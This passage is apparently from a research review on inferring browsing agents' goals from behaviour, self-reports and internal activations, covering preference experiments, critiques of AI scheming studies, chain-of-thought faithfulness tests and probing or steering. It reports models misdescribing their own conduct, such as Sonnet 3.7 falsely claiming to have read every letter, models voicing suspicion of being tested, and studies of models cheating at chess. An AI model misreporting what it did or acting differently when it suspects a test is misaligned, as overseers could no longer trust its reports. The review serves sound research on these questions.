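No test can remove all of the ambiguity, because different rewards can represent the same preferences. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which differ only in scale and zero point. An agent that is indifferent to everything could behave in any way, so no experiment can completely rule out indifference.

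The rest of the ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments. If the gallery link is always at the top of the page, the agent may be pursuing photographs or whatever is at the top. An experimenter can tell which by moving the link. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead to results can remove all ambiguity of this kind with a few well-chosen environments.

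The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the experimenter knows how each environment works. Arghal and colleagues consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models, which often act suboptimally. The result still supports varying the page and the task, because fifty runs in one environment can leave an ambiguity that a single change of layout would remove.

An agent's beliefs create a further difficulty. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly what each one does for its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the world that the AI might have. Both match everything it has observed, but they disagree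 about the new patients:

| Internal model | Expected success, treatment 0 | Expected success, treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second, even though its goal is the same. Its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has. Similarly, it may be impossible to predict from a browsing agent's record whether it will open a gallery on an unfamiliar site, because the record doesn't show what the agent expects to find there.

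Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can use an agent's past behaviour to rule out at least one decision in a new setting. This condition is more likely to hold when the new circumstances were already common in the data. If an agent has often encountered photo links and ignored them, an observer can fairly safely predict that it will ignore one on another page. Like Amin and Singh, Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent picks the action that best serves its own goals, so a real agent that makes mistakes will be harder to predict.

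### Lessons from the talking apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn about errors that researchers themselves make. They compare research on whether AI models scheme (covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected impressive moments like this without working out how often they would occur by chance.

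The psychologist Herb Terrace, at first an enthusiast, recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers. He counted the signs and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of AI scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and wording that implies models have minds. In one study of models that cheat at chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, although these may just be bad moves. In another, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, which is hard to distinguish from obedience. The same problem arises when an agent avoids a gallery because its instructions mention the downside.

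Their criticism applies well to the Yellowstone clip, although they were not writing about browsing agents. The clip shows one striking moment with no count of uneventful sessions, and saying that Claude "took a break" attributes a motive to it that nobody tested. Selective reporting could also make detours seem to favour charming pages. If Claude had wandered off to a page of tax tables, the staff might have treated it as a bug and never mentioned it. An experimenter should therefore decide in advance what counts as a detour, and record every one before looking at where it went.

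Summerfield and colleagues reject perfect behaviour as a baseline because randomness alone will sometimes produce odd behaviour. Researchers have to compare an agent's behaviour on a page with its behaviour on a control page that differs in only one respect. Summerfield and colleagues accept that models might scheme, and better controls could equally support a richer explanation of a detour than a glitch. If an agent visited scenery more often than equally prominent tax tables, and stopped when the gallery was empty or a visit took much more effort, the claim that its detours were only a glitch would lack evidence.

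## Whether agents have stable preferences and report them accurately

Emptying a gallery or charging for visits can show what one detour depends on, but not whether the agent has a lasting preference for photographs. The detour can express a preference only if the agent has one. Researchers have looked for stable preferences by giving models no task, letting them choose where to go or what to work on, and asking which of two outcomes they prefer. Some models choose quite consistently, but their explanations of what they do are less reliable.

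### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models without a task. Each agent worked in cycles, and the note it wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who could reply but not start a conversation. The instructions told it that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

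| What the agent did | Example | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built something | o3 designed a route-finding algorithm modelled on ants | All of GPT-5 and o3, one of Grok 4 |
| Ran experiments on itself | Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to predict its own next action | Two of Claude Sonnet 4, one each of Gemini and Grok |
| Philosophised about its own nature | Claude Opus 4.1 compared its identity to a jazz improvisation | All of Opus 4.1, two of Gemini, one each of Sonnet and Grok |

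Three of the six models followed the same pattern every time. If the labels had been assigned at random in the same proportions, three or more models would have been this consistent only about 3% of the time, so the models probably differ. But Szeider set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, between 0 and 0.2 for every model, and low temperatures make repeated runs more alike.

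The instructions were also likely to prompt philosophical responses, because they described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it existed in cycles. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and architecture, not to self-awareness.

These agents had no browser, so they could not have looked at photographs. The AI Village, a public project run by AI Digest, comes closer to free browsing because it gives models from several companies their own computers to operate. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, the agents usually get a new goal each Monday. In October 2025 the organisers let each agent choose its own goal for a week. AI Digest reports that the agents picked projects such as generative art, news digests and "NASA bots".

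That sounds more like work than leisure, but the organisers had asked for goals, which would discourage idling. They had also announced a short holiday in July, with the message "do whatever you prefer!". The project's timeline describes whole weeks in a sentence or two, so it could easily omit ten minutes in a photo gallery. AI Digest also warns that these summaries, written by Claude, may be inaccurate. Nobody appears to have published a count of the pages that free agents open, or a test that lets an idle agent choose between photographs and other pages. The choices between edited images described earlier were always part of a task.

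### Choosing a room when it has a price

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they liked with where they went. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers asked each model 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about, and picked out the most frequent themes.
2. They built a virtual corridor with four rooms, each holding 20 letters to the model. One room's letters were about the model's own favourite themes. The others held coding problems, repetitive chores and criticism of the model.
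3. The agent toured every room and saw the opening words of each letter. It could then enter rooms, read letters or wait.
4. In two-thirds of the sessions, once the agent had read four letters, the software began to charge or pay coins for entering a room.

When the software charged, the favourite room cost 20 coins and the room of criticism cost 2, and the agent had 200 coins to spend. When it paid, the agent earned 2 coins in the favourite room and 20 in the room of criticism. The table shows the share of the letters an agent read that came from its favourite room, averaged over ten sessions. An even split would give 25%.

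| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 behaved much as their answers had suggested. Sonnet 4 went to its favourite room first in every session. Sonnet 3.7 did not follow its answers. It mentioned AI 78 times in 100 replies to one question, yet it read letters about the themes in its answers barely more often than an agent choosing at random.

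Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold difference in price should have driven visits to the favourite room close to zero, so even a 28% share indicates a strong preference. This overstates what the coins meant to the agents. Coins bought nothing except entry, and Tagliabue and Dung admit that they gave the agents no reason to save or spend them. The agents also paid to enter a room, not to read each letter. In the sessions with charges, Opus 4 read six letters from its favourite room on average, which it could have done with a single payment of 20 coins, a tenth of its budget. Opus 4 often misjudged how many coins it had left, and Sonnet 4 didn't understand that it could stay in a room after paying once, so it is hard to say what either took the price to be.

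The sessions with payments are more informative because they show how easily payment can displace a preference. Sonnet 4 read 4.6 letters of criticism per session, for coins that had no stated use, and only 2.5 about its own themes. Opus 4 still read slightly more about its own themes (3.6 letters against 3.3), but over ten sessions that gap could easily be luck. If a browsing agent's taste for photographs were as fragile as Sonnet 4's taste for philosophy, an assigned task with a real reward would probably override it most of the time.

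### Choosing between tasks

Anthropic has studied its models' preferences since 2025, when it released the Claude 4 family along with qualitative research on the models' welfare. That research described a "spiritual bliss attractor state", one of the themes the models kept returning to. Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations. Using such a tool is better evidence of a preference than saying they dislike abuse, because it ends the conversation.

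Anthropic's later tests are more systematic. *Task Preferences*, an unofficial summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which the model repeatedly chose between two tasks drawn from 3,600 synthetic ones. For every model tested, the best predictors of a task's appeal were how helpful, harmless and difficult it seemed. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than any other model's. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that allow a lot of autonomous exploration.

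Looking at photographs of geysers is easy and helps nobody, so the other preferences favour returning to the coding task, even though a preference for exploration might seem to favour wandering around the web. Training rewards helpful and harmless behaviour directly, so it is unsurprising that models choose tasks with those qualities. Choosing one of two tasks on offer also differs from abandoning a task halfway through.

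A model may choose differently in a laboratory than at work, particularly if it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026, voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that thinks it is in a welfare interview might name the tasks a good assistant ought to like. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "few surprises" in the welfare assessment of these models.

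### The case for coherent utilities

A preference for one room or one kind of task could be an isolated habit. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim much more broadly in *Utility Engineering* that large models have coherent values covering almost anything one might ask about. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B".

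The researchers summarised the answers with a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which measures how much the model's valuation fluctuates from one question to the next:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the figure falls to 69%.

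A model's preferences are cyclic if, for example, it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to ten dollars, and ten dollars to a kayak. No set of utilities can describe such preferences. A model choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of these sets in the largest models. The utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

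The team then checked whether the utilities predict free-form answers. One question asked which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is one of the few results that connect a model's ranking to a decision it makes without a list of options, but the models still often named something else, and they never had to act on their answers.

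A model can rank outcomes coherently without caring about them. Most people would rather see poverty fall than an asteroid hit the Earth, and a model trained on enough human writing can reproduce that order. Larger models also had increasingly similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably because they were trained on overlapping text. But they argue that these utilities have much more structure than a simple bias and increasingly guide decisions. The evidence on decisions matters more for a browsing agent, because an agent can know that people like Yellowstone without leaving its work to look at it.

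### Option order

Models often favour whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. Suppose a model prefers $x$ to $y$ by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but also favours the first option by 2 on the same scale. It chooses $x$ 92% of the time when $x$ comes first and 18% of the time when $x$ comes second. The average is 55%, which correctly indicates a slight preference for $x$. A model that always chooses the first option averages 50%, the same as an indifferent model.

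Averaging is a sensible way to estimate the preference, but it hides how little the preference may affect a given choice. A web page shows its links in only one order, and when $y$ comes first, the model in this example clicks $y$ 82% of the time despite preferring $x$. The bias of 2 is realistic, since the letter A shifted the newer models' choices by 0.8 to 2.2 on the same scale in Kim and colleagues' shelf experiment. A preference for photographs would have to be stronger than this bias to show up reliably from an unfavourable position.

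### Wording and format

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and with labels other than A and B. The preference rankings stayed highly correlated. When they placed the questions inside long records of software work, GPT-4o-mini's preferences drifted very little. This result counts against the idea that a long coding session gradually changes what a model prefers.

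A high correlation over 500 outcomes doesn't show that a model makes close comparisons consistently. The outcomes range from winning a large sum of money to global devastation, so a model that always ranks the extremes in the same order will score well even if it often reverses neighbouring items.

Questions about the model itself gave much less stable results. Tagliabue and Dung adapted a psychological questionnaire in which people rate 42 statements about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Total scores range from 42 to 294, with higher scores meaning greater reported wellbeing. They put each statement to a fresh copy of the model, repeated the questionnaire 20 times, and then added requests that should not have affected the answers.

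| Added to the question | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 177.7 | 170.3 | 210.0 |
| Reply inside a block of code | 204.0 | 190.6 | 212.6 |
| End sentences with a mathematical symbol | 194.1 | 172.2 | 194.4 |
| First rate an unrelated dialogue | 198.7 | 202.2 | 253.1 |
| Pretend to dislike cats | 195.5 | 198.0 | 235.7 |

Asking for a block of code raised Opus 4's score by 26 points. The increase is only about 0.6 of a point per statement on a seven-point scale, but more than five times the typical variation between repeated runs. The answers were consistent with one another within each format, so the models were not answering at random. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the questionnaire does not track one stable state.

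This is compatible with the stable rankings, because a request that makes a model more positive about everything changes its ratings but not which of two things it prefers. Since ratings can shift this way, an agent's statement about how much it enjoys scenery is a poor measure of its taste unless the agent gives the same answer when asked in other formats.

A model's self-description also depends on the rest of its input. After ten cycles, Szeider had every model take over every agent's history and rate its own level of experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human adult). Grok 4 gave itself 1 with histories from its own runs, but averaged 9.3 with histories written by Claude Sonnet 4.

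A similar shift appears in a much newer model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model put the chance that it matters morally at 41%. When it had access to internal documents and a draft of its own system card, its estimate fell to between 15% and 35%. This isn't necessarily a fault, since additional evidence can be a good reason to change one's mind, but a single answer would have wrongly suggested a settled view. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, Mowshowitz reads Claude Opus 4.7 as having warned that its self-reports could not be trusted, because it was giving approved answers.

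Anthropic considers Mythos Preview's self-reports more reliable than those of earlier models. *Section 5*, another part of the unofficial summary, gives three reasons: the model's answers were less formulaic, leading questions changed them less, and its stated preferences correlated with its internal representations of emotion.

### When the diary and the behaviour disagree

The software in the room experiment also prompted the agents for a diary entry every 30 seconds. In one session with payments, Sonnet 4 found that it could collect coins by repeatedly entering the room of criticism, and it gathered 1,162. It wrote in its diary that there was "something almost magnetic about confronting these voices". But it had stopped reading the letters by then, so the coins, rather than the fascination it described, explain its behaviour.

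Opus 4 did much the same in one session and described its presence in the room as a "meaningful service". Sonnet 3.7 described its behaviour more accurately. It collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes and wrote that it had shifted to "efficiency-driven behavior". The models that described their inner lives most richly were therefore not the most accurate about their own behaviour.

One of Szeider's agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested its self-knowledge by predicting that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about complex systems. When the cycle started, it opened its stored notes instead. It then reported having felt a "strong internal pull" to return to its core identity before acting. A more ordinary explanation is that an agent with a memory tool tends to check its notes first. A prediction is a more useful test than an explanation given afterwards,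 because the agent can't adjust it to fit what happened, but this was a single attempt.

Agents also give wrong explanations for ordinary mistakes. During the week when agents in the AI Village chose their own goals, they kept struggling with what they believed were faults in the platform, but AI Digest judged that most were the agents' own errors with the interface. An agent that landed on a gallery by accident could likewise give a sincere-sounding but wrong explanation for being there.

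### Planting a cue

Diaries come after the action, or between actions. The chain of thought comes before, which makes it look like a better record of the agent's reasons. It is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually influenced the answer. Researchers can test this by planting an influence themselves:

1. They put a set of questions to the model and record its answers.
2. They ask again with a cue that favours one answer, such as a note that an expert thinks it is B.
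3. They take the cases in which the model ends up with the cued answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

Suppose a model chooses B on 10 questions out of 100 without the cue and on 50 with it. The cue then accounts for about 40 of those 50 answers. If the model credits the cue in its reasoning in 12 cases, it disclosed the influence at most 30% of the time. Counting every mention of the cue would overstate disclosure, because a model can write that an expert favours B, say it will work out the answer independently, and choose B anyway.

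Yu and colleagues' restyled pages amount to a cue test of this kind for browsing agents, with colour as the cue. If their click and mention figures cover the same trials, GLM-4.1V clicked the green item without mentioning it in at least 37 of every 100 trials. It would have clicked the item in 28 of every 100 without the green background. Even if all 28 of those clicks are among the 37, colour produced at least 9 clicks that the model didn't attribute to colour. The true number is probably much higher, because the researchers counted any mention of the item, even one that didn't refer to its colour.

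Reasoning can mislead by omission, but it can also be correct and still not control the model's choice, as Mishra and colleagues' always-A experiment showed. To check for this in a browsing agent, an experimenter could delete a sentence such as "I'd like to look at something nicer" from the chain of thought and let the model continue. If the model still opens the gallery just as often, the sentence did not cause that choice.

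A model's failure to mention a cue is not evidence of dishonesty, because the model may have no access to the computation that led to its click, much as people can't report most of what their visual system does. Tests of introspection examine whether models have any such access by comparing a model's reports with known changes to its internal states.

### A detour explained as a break

The phrase "took a break" came from Anthropic's staff, and no published text shows Claude giving that reason for looking at Yellowstone. Even if Claude had, the explanation would need checking, because human writing contains many accounts of people looking at pictures when they are tired of working and far fewer of agents misreading a coordinate. A model asked why it visited a gallery could easily draw on the first kind of account.

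In the room experiment, all three models spent long periods doing nothing, although there were always letters left to read. This is the nearest recorded equivalent of a break. Opus 4 wrote of "a need to pause and integrate these experiences". Sonnet 4 almost never described its pauses as restful, and wrote instead of "a curious state of completion". Sonnet 3.7 falsely claimed to have read everything.

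Similar idleness thus came with three different explanations. Tagliabue and Dung suspect that their software contributed to the problem in the two Sonnet models. It told the agents how many letters there were only at the start, and this information later dropped out of their input. An agent that has forgotten about the remaining letters will stop reading whether or not it needs a rest. This explains Opus 4's behaviour less well, because it sometimes refused to continue without a pause. But the software listed waiting as an available action and repeatedly prompted the agents to reflect, so neither the pause nor the commentary was entirely spontaneous.

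An experimenter could test whether such explanations are accurate by causing some of the detours. For example, the agent clicks a link labelled as programming documentation, and the website sends it to a photo gallery. The agent didn't choose the gallery, so if it later says that it wanted a break, it has made up the reason. The experimenter then asks the same question about detours that the agent started itself, and compares the answers.

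If the agent claims to have wanted a break after 40% of the detours it started and 10% of those it was redirected into, the claim favours a self-started detour by a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. If the rate is 40% for both kinds, the claim is not evidence of who started the detour. Even a self-started detour could still be a response to a bright thumbnail.

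## What interpretability shows about goals and choices inside a model

An agent's explanation of a detour can be wrong, so researchers may learn more from the computation that produced the click. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. Researchers have used it to find where a small network represents its target and to switch which of two tasks a language model picks. The same methods could in principle show whether a browsing agent weighs looking at a photo gallery against continuing its task, although most results so far come from mazes and simple choices.

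### Probing, steering and ablation

Suppose a browsing agent sometimes leaves a code editor for a photo gallery, and a researcher suspects that an internal representation of "this link leads to photographs" drives the click. As the agent reads a page, each layer of its network produces a list of activations, $x$, for every token. The researcher collects these for many pages with such a link and many without, then trains a probe:

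$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score $s$ is high when the link is there and low when it isn't. If the probe also works on new pages, the activations contain information about whether the link is there.

Steering adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + c\,v$$

The direction can be the probe's weights or the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of page. If the agent uses this representation, a positive $c$ should make it behave more as if the link led to photographs, and a negative $c$ less so.

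Ablation removes the representation. One way is to delete the part of the activations that lies along $v$:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. In a toy network with two activations, the first of which tracks photographs, this turns (4, 1) into (0, 1). If pages without photographs normally produce a first activation of 1, a value of 0 is abnormal and could disrupt the agent for unrelated reasons. Researchers therefore often copy the value from another page instead.

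A probe can succeed even if the agent doesn't use the information the probe detects. Much of the information a network carries about its input stays readable whether or not it affects the output. A probe might detect a page's dark background perfectly even though the agent would click in the same places on a white one. It might also detect something that accompanies photo links, such as the layout of travel sites, rather than the photos themselves. A complex probe can even learn to recognise photographs from raw information that the agent never processed in that way. To show that the agent uses the representation, the researcher has to change it, see the behaviour change, and check that a random edit of the same size has less effect.

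The best direction for reading a concept is not always the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two directions in three families of language models. They differed clearly for truthfulness and sentiment, and less clearly for the concept "unknown". If steering along a probe's direction fails, the model may still use the information in another form.

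### The network that looked for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. In later mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and that corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

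Three distances predicted which way the agent would go with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for path length, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the agent more than its walking distance alone would predict. The agent received the maze as an image, so this resembles being drawn to something nearby in the image and navigating skilfully towards it.

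About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 with high activations at the cheese's position. To test these, they replaced the activations with ones from a different maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 11% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in a different place, the move changed in 40%. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position to the rest of the network, but the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

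The researchers then set one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels redirected it slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

To suppress the goal, they subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. This made the agent substantially less likely to move towards the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. An experimenter who had only added the cheese vector, or only subtracted the corner vector, could have wrongly concluded that the representation didn't matter.

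Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the edit may have removed the agent's information about the cheese without changing its tendency to pursue it. Similarly, if a browsing agent stops visiting a gallery after an edit, the edit may have made the gallery less attractive to the agent or stopped the agent from detecting it.

### Reading and rewriting a plan

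Finding a target inside a network doesn't show that the network plans how to reach it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game for trying out moves. They counted its behaviour as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

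The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would next push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe read only the 32 activations for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board itself, so they were not computing the answers by themselves. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

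The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists largely of examples. In one, the decoded plan first showed an appealing but impossible route for a box, then a longer route that worked. The researchers also made the agent wait five steps before moving, and its decoded plans became more accurate during that time, as they would if the agent were using it to search.

To test the third requirement, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's directions to the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after edits of similar size along random directions.

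| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random edit | Route of a box | Random edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, but the agent followed the rewritten plans much more reliably. This is the strongest internal evidence of something like deliberation in any of these systems, though it comes from a small network in a game where the researchers could guess in advance what a plan would consist of. It is much less obvious which parts of a web page a plan would cover.

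### A language model's map of its maze

Arghal and colleagues, who ran the text-maze tests with the useless key, also used probes on GPT-OSS-20B to classify each position in a maze as a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% at the maze size where it did best. A linear probe was right 39.1% of the time on mazes of that size. The model may store the maze in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the larger probe may compute part of the layout itself.

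The probe rarely missed the goal but often labelled the squares around it as the goal too. Its best single guess was, on average, less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest mazes.

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues reasonably call this broadly consistent, but about 87% were optimal in the real maze, so the map predicted the moves slightly less well than the maze did. They also found that many wrong moves made sense on the map, but this result needs a comparison with chance. In an open space, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a random move will often look sensible on any map. The map explained 88% of wrong moves in mazes with few walls and 37% in the most crowded ones, which fits this concern.

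The information in the activations changed as the model reasoned. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards, while the probe's accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were slightly easier to decode before reasoning, but even then the probe got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. If browsing agents work in the same way, researchers should look for the options on a page in the activations before reasoning and for the next click in those afterwards.

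Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's move by copying in activations from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never worked in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once worked when they replaced the activations for either the maze description or the last token before the answer. But replacing every layer of the description is close to giving the model a different maze, so we learn little from it about where the model makes its decision.

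### The belief-action gap

An agent can make a bad move because it misunderstands its situation, values the wrong result, or fails to act on what it knows and values. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by analysing 3,194 decisions that GPT-OSS-20B made in a text maze with a key and a locked door.

Probes supplied an estimate of the model's belief, $\hat{q}(s)$, the probability it seemed to give to each possible state $s$ of the maze. The researchers inferred the values $g$ that it seemed to give to states from its own moves, on the assumption that it tended to move to states it valued more. The belief-action gap for a move $a$ is

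$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that the move leads to. In an invented example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up would be worth 3.95. The gap is 1.48. If the agent knew exactly where it was, it could expect 5.34, so perfect information would be worth another 1.39. The gap measures the cost of not acting on what the agent believes, and the second figure measures the cost of uncertainty.

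The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. The probes' accuracy at locating the agent on new states also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%, while the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

The measurements leave room for doubt. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves on new states before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with about 25% for guessing. Because the values are inferred from the moves, a better fit would tend to make the gap smaller. A vaguer belief would also tend to shrink it, since averaging over many positions makes the four moves look more alike.

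Three simpler cases do not depend on the inferred values. In each, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked separately. The question may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't used when it moved. Still, an inability to read the maze does not explain the mistakes. A browsing agent could likewise open a gallery that it can identify as irrelevant to its code, without wanting to see the photographs.

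### When the decision forms

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forced it to pick a move. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average, then typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model wrote a clear conclusion, its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before.

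Repeated switching might reflect a comparison of alternatives, but an unstable guess would also produce it. Better information does not seem to explain the switches, since only 14 of 682 coincided with any of the model's answers about the maze changing from wrong to right or the reverse. It is also possible to tell only in hindsight when the model has settled on a move. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference had an 8.9% chance of switching again.

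Changing the written reasoning had a large effect on the model's choice of move. When the researchers paired one decision's maze with the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. Adding one sentence that recommended the model's second choice could also change its preferred move. This always worked when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and worked 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

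Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers steered the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could measure fairly well how decided the model was. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Copying in all the activations from another decision produced it in 20.8% of cases.

These results show that a model's written reasoning can affect its next action, even though that reasoning often omits real influences. They don't show that a given sentence was the original reason for the action. A model that follows any confident statement would respond to the added sentence in the same way, and an earlier preference may have produced both the sentence and the action.

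### A direction for preference

Mazes have an obvious goal, but a browsing agent may have to choose between very different activities. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation that covers such choices. They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, let the models pick one from each pair to complete, and used the choices to estimate utilities for 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations.

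On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probe still worked well on topics missing from its training, and it beat a probe that used a separate text-encoding model's representations of the same tasks. Its scores also tracked changes in preference. When the prompt included "you adore cheese", scores for tasks about cheese rose, and the model became more likely to choose them.

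The researchers then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. The chance that Gemma chose the favoured task went from about 1% to about 99% across the range of steering strengths. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Steering worked best at layer 23, whereas the probe detected preferences best at layer 32.

The direction may represent something broader than preference, such as general approval, because it also separated true statements from false ones. The probe's scores depended on the character the model was playing as well as on the content. When the model played an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its usual ranking. The same direction also controlled the choices of six other characters.

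One objection is that a language model's choices belong to a character it is playing. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying preference that stayed the same across characters, but the characters shared some internal machinery. A detour could therefore depend on the character in the prompt and still result from an internal evaluation of the options. The experiment covered only choices between two offered tasks, not decisions to leave a task midway.

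### Emotion concepts in Claude

In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as wording. For example, changing only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller from safe to dangerous changed the activations.

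The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and formatting data into tables scored 1374. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

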